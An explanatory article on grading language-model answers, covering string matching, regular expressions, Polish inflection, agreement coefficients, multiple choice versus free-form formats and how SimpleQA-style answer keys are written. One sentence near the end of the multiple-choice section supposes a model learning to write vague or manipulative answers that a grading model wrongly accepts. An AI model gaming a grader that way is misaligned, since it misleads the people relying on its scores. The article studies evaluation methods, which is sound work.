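# Grading free-form answers from language models: string matching, regular expressions and inflected words

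## How an answer from a language model becomes a score

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with the answers its creators consider correct. A model's score is usually the percentage of questions it gets right. If the questions ask for a letter from A to D, a few lines of code can compute the score. If the model has to write an answer, each answer must first be judged right or wrong, and most benchmarks use a program, called the grader, to do this. People can also grade answers, but they are slow. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) graded answers to hard exam questions by hand for *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They had the correct answers and a search engine, and each answer took more than a minute on average.

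### What a test can read from a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce text, a program picks one token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again, until it reaches a stopping condition. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0 the program always picks the most probable token, so the same question should yield the same text.

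A test can score a language model in two ways. Likelihood scoring reads the probability the model assigns to each of several fixed answers, without having it write anything. The other method is to have the model write an answer, called the response from here on, and grade it. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes both methods, drawing on three years of maintaining lm-eval, a popular library for running benchmarks. Likelihood scoring needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial providers withhold or restrict. Anyone who can send the model a question can collect written responses, which are also closer to what people use chatbots for.

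Free-form answers also raise what Biderman and colleagues call the Key Problem. The same idea can be worded in many ways, so a fair grader has to recognise when two different texts mean the same thing. The best automatic tools for this are language models, the same kind of system being tested.

### Grading as a membership test

Chandak and colleagues define grading formally. Let S be the set of all finite texts a model could output, and let A(Q) be the subset of S that answers question Q correctly. The model receives Q and produces a response R, and the grader decides whether R is in A(Q). This definition assumes that every response is definitely right or definitely wrong, which depends as much on the wording of the question as on the grader.

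If A(Q) had only one member, the grader could compare two strings of characters and stop there. For most questions it has a great many. Take "In which city is Wawel Castle?", with *Kraków* as the reference answer, meaning the answer that the benchmark's authors recorded as correct. All of these responses are right:

- Kraków
- Cracow, or Krakow without the accent
- Wawel Castle stands in Kraków, on a hill above the Vistula.
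- It is in the capital of Poland's Lesser Poland province.
- W Krakowie (Polish for "in Kraków")

The list could go on indefinitely, since you can always add another harmless clause to a correct sentence. Mathematics has the same difficulty in principle, because 1/2, 0.5 and 3/6 are just three of the endless ways to write one number. But Chandak and colleagues point out that rules of symbolic equivalence can often determine whether two mathematical answers are the same. Ordinary language has no comparable set of rules for paraphrase.

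A working grader therefore uses a list or rule in place of A(Q), and G(Q) is the set of responses that this list or rule accepts. For the castle question, G(Q) might contain only three spellings of the city's name. A benchmark can also avoid the problem by offering answer options, which leaves only one correct output, or by having a second language model do the comparison.

### One response, four steps

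Suppose the instructions tell the model to finish with a line that starts "Final answer:". The model writes a sentence about Wawel Hill and then, on a new line, `Final answer: **Kraków**.` The asterisks are markup for bold type. A typical grader processes this response in four steps.

1. **Extraction.** The grader looks for the words "Final answer:" and keeps what follows on that line, `**Kraków**.`
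2. **Normalisation.** It removes differences that should not count. Here it deletes everything except letters, digits and spaces and puts the rest in lower case, which leaves `kraków`.
3. **Comparison.** It checks the result against the accepted answers, which have gone through the same normalisation: `kraków`, `krakow`, `cracow`. Under the rule called exact match, the two strings must be equal character for character. They are.
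4. **Verdict.** The response earns one point. Anything that equals none of the three strings earns zero.

A grader that skips the first step compares the whole response, including the mention of the hill, with a single word. If it skips the second, it marks a correct answer wrong because of the asterisks.

*Evaluating Polish linguistic and cultural competency in large language models* (Dadas, Grębowiec and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 600 hand-written questions graded entirely by rules. The benchmark sends each question as a single message at temperature 0. Its program strips the response to letters and numbers, lowercases it, reduces each word to its dictionary form and then tests the conditions attached to that question, for instance that certain words occur or that others do not. Most conditions apply to the whole normalised response, so there is no separate extraction step.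 A response scores one point if it meets every condition and zero otherwise, and the final result is the percentage of points won. Running all 600 questions on GPT-4o, then one of the strongest commercial models, cost less than a dollar.

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) divides the errors of pattern-based grading into parsing failures, where the program cannot find the answer in the response, and matching errors, where it finds the answer but wrongly rejects it. Separating them is useful because they have different causes. Larger models tended to make fewer formatting mistakes, but correct formatting did not guarantee an accurate score. Gemma-3 models followed the required format on tasks that involved extracting an answer from a passage, but still scored well below their true accuracy, often because their answers were too wordy to match.

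### Patterns for strings

Most extraction, and some comparison, relies on regular expressions, or regexes. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) defines a regular expression as an algebraic notation for a set of strings. A short pattern can therefore test whether a string belongs to a set that would be tedious or impossible to list. Most characters in a pattern stand for themselves, and a few have special meanings.

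| Pattern | How it works | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| `colou?r` | `?` makes the character before it optional | *color* and *colour* |
| `[CK]ra[ck][oó]w` | square brackets allow any one of the characters inside them | *Kraków*, *Krakow*, *Cracow* and five other strings |
| `Final answer: (.+)` | `.` is any character except a line break, `+` means one or more of them, and the parentheses store what they enclose | the rest of the line after "Final answer: " |

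The second pattern has two choices in each of three places, so it matches eight strings. Three are real spellings of the city's name. The other five, such as *Kracow*, are misspellings, but accepting them does little harm here. The third pattern carries out the extraction step in the example above. Its parentheses form a capture group: the grader matches the whole pattern but passes on only the part inside them. By default, `+` matches as many characters as it can, so the group runs to the end of the line and includes the asterisks and the full stop, which normalisation then has to remove.

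### Word forms

Polish also poses a difficulty that spelling variants do not, which is inflection, the change in a word's form that marks things like number, tense or case. English has some inflection. The verb *walk* also appears as *walks*, *walked* and *walking*, and a dictionary lists all four under *walk*, which is their lemma. Polish has much more, and it inflects proper names too. The lemma *Kraków* becomes *Krakowa* in "of Kraków" and *Krakowie* in "in Kraków". If a question in Polish asks where the castle is, the natural reply is *w Krakowie*. Exact match rejects this reply because it equals none of the three accepted strings, so a model that uses the correct case loses the point.

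The usual remedy is lemmatisation, which reduces each word to its lemma. It turns *krakowie* back into *kraków* before the comparison. Dadas and colleagues consider it necessary for languages with rich morphology, whose words take many forms. *PUMA* (2026), a more recent Polish benchmark, also looks for required words and phrases in the response, and it normalises the text first because Polish morphology is rich.

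### Two ways to be wrong

Whatever method a grader uses, its verdict on a response can go wrong in two directions.

| | The response is correct | The response is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The grader accepts it** | True positive: "Kraków" | False positive: "Warsaw, about 250 km north of Kraków", if the rule only looks for the word *Kraków* |
| **The grader rejects it** | False negative: "W Krakowie", under exact match | True negative: "Warsaw" |

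False negatives (responses in A(Q) but not in G(Q)) lower a model's score, and false positives (responses in G(Q) but not in A(Q)) raise it.

Fixing one kind of error often increases the other. Jurafsky and Martin show this with a regex meant to find the English article *the*. The pattern `the` misses *The* at the start of a sentence, which is a false negative. `[tT]he` fixes that but still matches the letters inside *other* and *there*, which are false positives. `\b[tT]he\b` removes those by using `\b` to mark the edges of the word. An answer key goes through the same kind of revision, except that nobody knows in advance what the models will write.

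A score can also be correct even when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the grader rejects 10 of the correct answers and accepts 10 of the wrong ones. The grader still reports the true score of 70%, despite misjudging one answer in five. If another model phrases its answers differently, the grader could make far more of one error than the other, and the reported score would then be wrong. Testing a grader therefore requires checking its verdicts one by one, normally against a human's.

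### Agreement beyond chance

Bad graders look better than they are under percent agreement, the obvious measure for such a check, which is the share of responses on which grader and human give the same verdict. Chandak and colleagues give two examples. If a model is right 70% of the time, a grader that accepts every answer without reading it agrees with the truth on 70% of responses. A grader that can judge only 60% of responses and flips a coin for the rest will be right on half of the remaining 40%, so its agreement comes to 80%.

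Scott's π, a coefficient that dates from 1955, corrects for this. Write Po for the observed agreement and Pe for the agreement to expect by chance. Then

π = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

The denominator is the most by which agreement could exceed chance, and the numerator is the amount by which the two graders' agreement did exceed it. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and anything worse than chance gives a negative value. Pe depends on m, the average of the shares of responses that the two graders accept. Two graders who accept responses at random at that rate will both accept a response with probability m² and both reject it with probability (1 − m)², so Pe = m² + (1 − m)².

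Suppose two graders agree on 90 of 100 responses and accept 80% on average. Then Pe = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and π = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, well below the raw agreement of 0.90. For the grader that reported the correct score of 70% by luck, Po is 0.80 and Pe is 0.58, so π is about 0.52. The grader that accepts everything gets a π of about −0.18. On a test where half the responses are correct, the grader that flips a coin gets exactly 0.6, the share of responses it could judge without flipping.

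The correction for chance matters most when one verdict dominates. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example where 95% of items fall into one of two categories. Two annotators would then agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so 90% agreement is below the chance level. Much the same problem arises when grading very strong or very weak models, because nearly all their responses deserve the same verdict.

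A better-known coefficient, Cohen's κ, has the same formula but computes chance agreement from each grader's own acceptance rate instead of the average. The two values are often close. In another of Artstein and Poesio's examples, with an observed agreement of 0.7, π is 0.341 and κ is 0.348. But as Chandak and colleagues explain, for a fixed level of observed agreement, κ rises as the two acceptance rates move apart, so a grader that is much too strict or much too lenient would get a higher κ because of its bias.

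Neither coefficient measures whether verdicts are correct, since two people can share a mistaken belief and agree perfectly. A high π against human verdicts is therefore only as reliable as those verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) dealt with this by choosing material on which people hardly ever disagree, nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. In a preliminary check, individual human graders matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time, with an average π of 0.96. The paper then tested exact match, ignoring case, against human verdicts. Exact match fell 26 points short of the human level in percent agreement and 64 points short in π, on a scale where perfect agreement is 100.

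## Choosing between answer options and free-form answers

Most of these grading errors cannot occur if the model has to pick its answer from a fixed set, either the options of a multiple-choice question or a short list of labels, such as *positive* and *negative* for film reviews. Both kinds of test are classification-style benchmarks. A multiple-choice test gives the model a question with one correct answer and several wrong ones, called distractors.

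### Why tests with fixed answers spread

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, trace the multiple-choice format to a reading test that Frederick Kelly devised in Kansas in 1914. The US Army tried the format on a large scale in 1917, but marking was laborious until IBM helped to automate it. Kelly later warned that such tests reduce learning to finding shortcuts, as Chandak and colleagues note.

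Researchers who built language software first borrowed multiple-choice questions from human exams and then wrote their own. They also produced many tests whose answers are labels from a closed list. Biderman and colleagues point out that many benchmarks date from a time when researchers fine-tuned models on a known set of labeled examples. These models could output only a label, so grading their answers was trivial. Models that write text have since replaced them, but the old tests are still in use.

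Researchers had another reason to keep using answer options with early text-generating models. A base model has been trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions, so it may well follow a question with another question. A tester can still check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the right option than to the wrong ones. Biderman and colleagues consider this a useful way to rank small or weak models that cannot yet write a good answer.

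Options also make grading easy and objective, because the grader only has to compare the chosen letter with the correct one. The chance level is known too. Blind guessing on a question with k options succeeds with probability 1/k, so a score of 25% on four-option questions is no evidence of knowledge. Free-form questions rarely have a known chance level, although guessing seldom succeeds on them.

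### Reading a choice from a model

A tester who has settled on options still needs a way to find out which one the model chooses. Likelihood scoring relies on the log-probability of an answer. Suppose the prompt is x and the answer y consists of the tokens y₁ to yₘ. The log-probability of y is the sum over its tokens, each given everything before it:

log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

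To compute this, a program appends the answer to the prompt, runs the model once and reads the probability of each answer token. Log-probabilities are at most zero, and values closer to zero mean a more probable answer.

In the simplest method, the prompt lists the options as A to D, and the program checks which of these four tokens has the highest probability. This takes only one run of the model. However, the model has to connect each letter with the text beside it, and some models fail at this even when they seem to know the answer.

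A second method adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each option's full text and compares the sums. It works even if the prompt contains only the question and not the options, a variant called the cloze format. Every additional token adds a term that is zero or negative, so the sum favours short options. Testers therefore often divide it by the length of the option.

The division can change the result. Suppose option X has 2 tokens and a log-probability of −4.0, while option Y has 5 tokens and a log-probability of −6.0. The last two rows of the table include the further assumptions they need.

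| Rule | Option X | Option Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −4.0 | −6.0 | X |
| Average per token | −4.0 / 2 = −2.0 | −6.0 / 5 = −1.2 | Y |
| Average per byte, if X is 12 bytes long and Y is 15 | −0.33 | −0.40 | X |
| Gain from the question, if the sums without it are −4.5 and −8.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | Y |

X is about seven times as probable as Y by the sum. The per-token average is higher for Y because its individual tokens are easier to predict, which can happen just because a long option ends in a familiar phrase. The per-token average also depends on how the model splits text into tokens. Dividing by the number of bytes, the units in which computers store characters, removes that dependence. The last rule subtracts the log-probability that the option has without the question, which corrects for options that are common phrases anyway. Each rule is defensible, and lm-eval offers several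 of them, so readers can't tell from a paper that reports only "accuracy" whether the model got this question right.

The remaining method lets the model reason before it writes its choice, but the grader then has to find the letter in the response. Likelihood scoring of a bare answer doesn't allow reasoning, which may be why it does badly on hard problems. When Chandak and colleagues applied the cloze format to competition mathematics, its verdicts agreed little better than chance with whether the model could solve the problem in writing (Scott's π of 0.07).

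Biderman and colleagues measured how much the choice between letters and text matters. They ran five models on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options.

| Model | Cloze: text of the options | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

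When answering with a letter, the first two models score close to the chance level of 25%, although their cloze results suggest that they know some science. The strongest two gain more than 20 points from seeing the options and answering with a letter. Llama-2-7B leads Falcon-7B by 3 points with one method and 17 with the other.

### Three MMLU scores for one model

In 2023, a public dispute arose over scores on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. Users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking run by Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's model LLaMA-65B scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains that the company ran three public implementations of the test on the same models to find the cause.

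MMLU's original program compared the probabilities of the four letters and ignored all other tokens. HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford, required the model to produce the correct letter. If the most probable token was another word, such as "Zygote", the model got no point, even if the correct letter was the most probable of the four. The version of lm-eval behind the leaderboard compared the probabilities of whole answers, each consisting of the letter plus the option's text.

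| Model | Original | HELM | lm-eval, early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B lost about 15 points under lm-eval, and Falcon-40B moved from third place to first. GPT-NeoX-20B gained 7 points. The prompts also differed slightly, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole gap. The maintainers of lm-eval then changed their program to match the original.

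Implementations still differ, but the effect can be much smaller for strong models that write out their reasoning. Epoch AI, a research group, found that four libraries each used a different prompt for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. When it tried various prompts and temperatures on one of OpenAI's open models, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, this spread was not statistically significant.

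### How common classification is

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides figures to check whether most benchmarks are classification tests. The researchers searched 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and screening by a language model cut these to 522. A team of 29 experts then reviewed those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

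The reviewers recorded the form of answer that each benchmark asks for and could tick more than one box.

| Form of answer | Used at least partly | Used exclusively |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | 46.4% | 17.8% |
| Multiple choice | 40.0% | 18.5% |
| Short free response (a few words) | 38.5% | 13.2% |
| Other structured output, such as JSON | 21.1% | 8.6% |

The shares in the first column overlap, so they add up to 146%. The second column adds up to 58%, and the other 42% of benchmarks mixed several forms or used something else. Fewer than one in five relied on multiple choice alone, and most did not use it at all. The assumption is therefore wrong for this sample, even if some tests with fixed labels were counted as short free response.

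The same review found that 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching and 40.7% used nothing else. Exact matching can compare written words and numbers as well as option letters, so these figures don't show how common classification was. Likelihood scoring was rare. The reviewers counted 32 metrics that needed access to the model's internals, such as its token probabilities, and 422 that needed only its output.

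These numbers are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and on average their labels overlapped by 72% for the form of answer but only 55% for the metric. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it counts every benchmark once, regardless of how many people use it.

Most new benchmarks did not depend on multiple choice, but some of the best-known scores did. According to Balepur and colleagues, multiple choice made up 32% of the tasks in HELM, 71% of those in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 79% of those on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Users' requests rarely resemble such tests. From an earlier analysis of ChatGPT conversations, Balepur and colleagues estimate that at most 7.2% of requests ask the model to evaluate or compare something, and nearly all the rest ask it to write.

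### What the options give away

When a question comes with answer options, the model only has to tell a correct answer from a few wrong ones instead of producing one itself. Chandak and colleagues tested how well a model can do this without seeing the question. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right answer from the options alone. They used a benchmark's own training questions if it had them, and otherwise trained on half of the test. They measured accuracy only on questions that the model had not trained on.

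| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy without the question | Share of the distance from chance to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

The last column makes tests with different numbers of options comparable. It shows the accuracy minus the chance level, divided by 100% minus the chance level.

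Three of these benchmarks were meant to improve on earlier versions. MMLU-Pro raises the number of options from four to ten, with extra wrong answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. In the original TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, a model could score well by picking the odd one out, so a later version has only two options per question. GoldenSwag, a subset of the everyday common sense test HellaSwag, was meant to reduce known faults, including this one. The trained model scored even higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, where it reached 87%.

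Some clues are easy to see. In one MMLU-Pro question, the correct option is a much longer list than the other nine. Another question asks for the total change in entropy when a gas expands under ideal, reversible conditions. Nine options have the unit J/K, and the correct one is a plain 0. When Chandak and colleagues gave this question to Google's Gemma-3-27B without options, it answered 2.89 J/K, which is the change for the gas alone, excluding its surroundings.

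The experiment shows that right and wrong options are statistically separable. The paper acknowledges that a model that sees both the question and the options does not necessarily exploit this. Given only the options, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro before its extra training and 41% afterwards. To learn what happens in normal use, researchers have to give models the same questions with and without options.

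### The same questions with and without options

In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, mainly comparing scores when models reasoned with the options in view and when they reasoned and answered without them. Models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher with options. The gap was even larger for reasoning models, which have learned to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options, while OpenAI's o3 scored 77% without them.

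Guessing accounts for part of such a gap. If a model can solve a share F of the questions unaided and guesses the rest among k options, it should get F + (1 − F)/k right. Raman and colleagues therefore define exploitation, E, as the accuracy with options, M, minus this figure:

E = M − [F + (1 − F)/k]

If a model answers 60% of questions correctly without options and 90% with four options, guessing should account for 10 points of the gain, so E is the other 20. Nearly every model in the study scored higher with options than guessing could explain.

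A model might also work out an answer that is slightly off and then choose the nearest option. This happened in about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right only with options. To look for other causes, Raman and colleagues showed models the options without the questions, as Chandak and colleagues had done, but did not train the models for the task. Most models still beat chance, and every reasoning model did better than every non-reasoning model.

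Grading errors may account for some of the gap too. The study graded written answers by rules, comparing numbers after rounding and checking formulas with algebra software. Such rules can reject correct answers, whereas a chosen letter is easy to grade. The study also used only a selection of questions, because many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options. Of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, 7,130 passed the first filters, and the main comparison used only those whose reference answers the rules could process.

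But a large gap remains even with better grading. Chandak and colleagues had people pick out the GPQA-Diamond questions that have one clear answer, and used a language model to compare written answers with the reference answers. Scores still fell by more than 20 points when they removed the options.

It mattered whether models reasoned before or after seeing the options. In another condition, models reasoned about the question alone, then saw the options and had to choose one immediately. Multiple choice remained a good stand-in for free-form performance under this restriction. The method does not work for models that always reason before they answer, because they can reason again once the options appear.

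The wrong option a model picks is also often a poor guide to the mistake it made, according to the summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* that the machine-learning conference ICML published in 2026. This makes it hard to interpret tests that offer typical misconceptions as wrong options and count which ones a model chooses.

Similar gaps appear outside text. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that scores on questions about videos were higher with answer options on every dataset and for every method. Models that could not see the video kept about half of their multiple-choice accuracy, some of which must come from guessing. However, the free-form scores changed by up to 14.7 points when a different language model judged the answers.

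*LongAudioSpan* (2026) compares the two formats question by question, using long audio recordings and five commercial models. It leaves aside the 39% of cases where the written answer received partial credit. In 19% of all cases the model was right only with options, and in 6% it was right only without them. On one question about the gist of a recording, all five models wrote the correct answer, but four of them picked a more dramatic distractor when given the options. Options usually raise scores, but they can mislead a model that can answer correctly without them.

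In Chandak and colleagues' tests, every model wrote longer responses when it had answer options. Typically, it solved the problem first, and if its result was not listed, it tried again or went through the options one by one. Longer responses take more compute to generate, so a multiple-choice test can take a lot of compute to run even though grading it takes little.

### The case for keeping multiple choice

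The results above are a problem only if a multiple-choice score is supposed to show what a model can produce unaided. Some tasks, such as ranking search results or comparing two drafts, consist of choosing among given candidates, and a test with options measures that skill directly. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber would keep the format for such tasks and for reading comprehension. They also argue that the main alternative, in which people or models judge open conversations, is hard to extend to every subject, hard to reproduce and easy to game.

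A model that picks the right option without seeing the question is not always cheating. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the options from three benchmarks. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 56% on ARC. One author sorted 180 written chains of reasoning from three of the models by strategy. Some strategies were shallow, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out options that were false in themselves, or guessed the missing question and answered that. When a model guessed the question on ARC, its guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases where it chose the right option, compared with 9% where it chose a wrong one.

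A student who can reconstruct an exam question from its answers knows something about the subject. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its choice, and the models may have seen some of these questions in training. Even a model that uses real knowledge to work backwards from the options may still be unable to answer without them, as the free-form format requires.

Chandak and colleagues favour free-form answers but give another reason to keep some multiple choice. A model could learn to write vague or manipulative answers that a grading model wrongly marks as correct, but this would not work on a program that only checks the chosen letter. They suggest reporting both scores, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that excels only under a grading model.

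### Repairs

Many of the proposed fixes come from education research. One is to write all the options in the same style and, if possible, have the same person or program write them. In HellaSwag, by contrast, people wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones. Another is to choose options from the same category. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger found an ARC question about exothermic reactions, which release heat. Its options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

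Contrast sets test whether a model uses the question at all. They pair two questions that have the same options but different answers. For example, "What do some aerosols block when they lower temperatures?" and "What increases moisture?" could both have the options *the sun* and *rain*. A model that uses only the options will tend to give the same answer to both questions and get one wrong.

Scoring can also discourage guessing. Negative marking deducts points for wrong answers and allows the model to decline to answer. With four options and a penalty of one third of a point, a random guess scores zero on average, because ¼ × 1 − ¾ × ⅓ = 0. The model can still use clues in the options to improve its guesses.

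Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, helps find bad questions. It uses the results of many models to estimate each model's ability, each question's difficulty, and how well each question separates strong models from weak ones. A question that weak models tend to get right and strong ones get wrong probably has a faulty answer key.

The evidence is weaker for two popular repairs. One is adding harder distractors, as MMLU-Pro does. For most of the models that Raman and colleagues tested without extra training, MMLU-Pro's options revealed less about the correct answer than MMLU's. But reasoning models exploited the options in MMLU-Pro more than other models exploited those in MMLU. MMLU-Pro's options also revealed more than MMLU's to a classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained. The generated distractors may contain patterns that a model picks up only with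 training.

The other repair is to offer "none of the above". Raman and colleagues substituted it for the correct answer in 1/k of the questions and for a distractor in the rest. When models reasoned about the question first, this lowered most models' scores by 2 to 15 points. With the question hidden, it cut reasoning models' lead over the others from about 13 points to 5. But in that test, reasoning models chose "none of the above" 56% of the time, although it was correct only 25% of the time, apparently because they inferred that there was a trick.

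*Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) goes much further and offers 100 options, which lowers the score expected from random guessing to 1%. The task is to find the one spelling mistake among similar, correct Korean examples. This format suits spelling because plausible alternatives are plentiful, but writing 99 good distractors for a history question would be far harder than listing the accepted answers.

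### Which format fits

The choice depends first on what the score is meant to measure. Answer options suit a test of whether a model can recognise or compare answers, but a test of whether it knows or can work out an answer should not show that answer. For example, "In which city is Wawel Castle?" needs no options, and listing Kraków alongside three other Polish cities would only make the question easier.

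The free-form version also has to be gradable, so it works best when the question has one short correct answer, or a few short ones that the authors can list. A question like "Which of these best explains the fall in prices?" depends on its options and has to be rewritten to stand alone. If a question has too many good answers to list, as with a summary or a translation, people or a model have to judge the response against set criteria.

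The choice may depend on the model. For a base model that does not reliably answer questions, likelihood scoring over fixed options is often the only practical method, and the report should state the exact scoring rule. A model that follows instructions can write its answer instead. If a test for such a model must keep its options, its authors can at least run a sample of suitable questions without them and publish both scores.

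## Writing the question and the list of accepted answers

A multiple-choice question usually has to be made more precise when its answer options are removed. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" is easy to grade if all four options are cities. Without options, "Chicago" and "at a law firm" are both correct, but a grader that accepts only the city will mark the second answer wrong. The author of a free-form question has to word it so that few answers are right, and then list those answers in a form that a program can check.

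### Questions with one answer

Many existing questions don't meet this standard. Chandak and colleagues searched MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond for questions that are specific enough to answer without the options and have only one correct answer. A language model first rated the 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, and about 5,500 scored high enough to keep. The researchers then checked a sample of 800 by hand and kept 493. They also checked all 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond by hand and kept 126. GPQA-Diamond therefore lost 36% of its questions, so the paper's description of the result as a loss of more than half is accurate only for MMLU-Pro.

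The filter also removed many of MMLU-Pro's questions on law, psychology and history, which left a larger share of science and engineering questions, where the answer is more often a number. A free-form score on the remaining questions therefore covers a different mix of subjects from the original benchmark. Authors who want to keep the original mix have to rewrite questions instead of discarding them.

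The best-known rules for writing such questions come from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues required each question to have a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time (*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024). Most fixes to a vague question add something its writer took for granted.

| What is missing | Vague question | Gradable question |
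|---|---|---|
| Kind of answer | Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet? | In which city did Barack and Michelle Obama meet? |
| Precision | When did Marie Curie die? | In what year did Marie Curie die? |
| Point in time | Who is Meredith's partner in *Grey's Anatomy*? | Who is Meredith's partner in Season 13 of *Grey's Anatomy*? |
| Measure and unit | How far is Kraków from Warsaw? | What is the straight-line distance from Kraków to Warsaw in kilometres, to the nearest ten? |

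Question writers for SimpleQA were not allowed to simply add "as of 2023", which Wei and colleagues thought would make the questions contrived. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a later collection of factuality tests, similarly requires that a fact either be static or have a date in the question, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?" Even a year can be too imprecise, since both Bill Clinton and George W. Bush would be correct if the question named 2001.

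The author can also ask for a short reply with an instruction such as "Give only the year." This leaves the model less room to add words that cause grading errors, without changing which facts are correct.

### Precision in the answer key

The reference answer should be exactly as precise as the question. If the question asks for a year and the reference answer is a full date, exact match will reject a correct year. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found such mismatches when they turned SimpleQA into a cleaner set of 1,000 questions.

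Numbers also need a tolerance. SimpleQA's original grader, a language model, had instructions to accept a number only if it was correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. The key gives 2,111,578 as the number of people who visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018. A model that answered 2,111,532 got no credit, although it was off by only 46 visitors. Haas and colleagues wrote an accepted range into the numerical answers:

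- Small counts of up to 50, and quantities that are exact by nature, still have to match exactly.
- Quantities between 51 and 10,000 get a margin of about 1%. For a reference answer of 8,282, the key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365.
- Larger quantities get about 5%.

On the same 1,073 questions, this raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4. The score is an F1, here the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. But the new ranges appear only in the key. The Edinburgh question still asks for "the exact number" of visitors, while its key accepts any figure within 5%. It would be fairer to state the tolerance in the question too.

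### Checking that the answer is indisputable

For SimpleQA, one person wrote each question and answer and linked to a supporting web page. A second person then answered the question without seeing the first answer, and the question stayed only if their answers agreed. To estimate how many errors remained, a third person answered 1,000 of the finished questions. The grader marked 56 of these answers wrong, but 15 of them were correct and 13 were the third person's mistakes. The other 28 came from faults in the questions or the answer key, so Wei and colleagues estimated the error rate at around 3%. This estimate assumes that the grader did not accept any wrong answers.

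The most common faults were ambiguity, contradictory sources and more than one correct answer. One question asked for the distance between two cities without saying whether by road or by air. Two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, so a question about the year had two right answers.

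Haas and colleagues removed a larger share. They first thinned out similar questions, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and balanced the topics, which left 1,218 questions. They then dropped 145 of these, or 12%, because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed too much. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 3% estimate, because they had chosen to keep more of the questions that leading models got wrong, and a model is especially likely to be marked wrong when the answer key is faulty.

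SimpleQA was also built to be hard. Its writers could keep a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models was wrong. To check that this had not made the test hard only for OpenAI's models, Wei and colleagues ran it on Anthropic's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and GPT-4o got 38.2%. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) notes that the models used during construction still influenced which questions got in. It also examines the demand for a single, indisputable answer, which suits facts found in written records, such as the official founding year of the Colombian town of Sonsón. The paper does not conclude that SimpleQA systematically excludes other kinds of knowledge, but a SimpleQA score should not be read as a measure of factual knowledge in general.

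The revised set, SimpleQA Verified, is still in use. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of frontier models, includes it among its factuality tests.

### Several names for one answer

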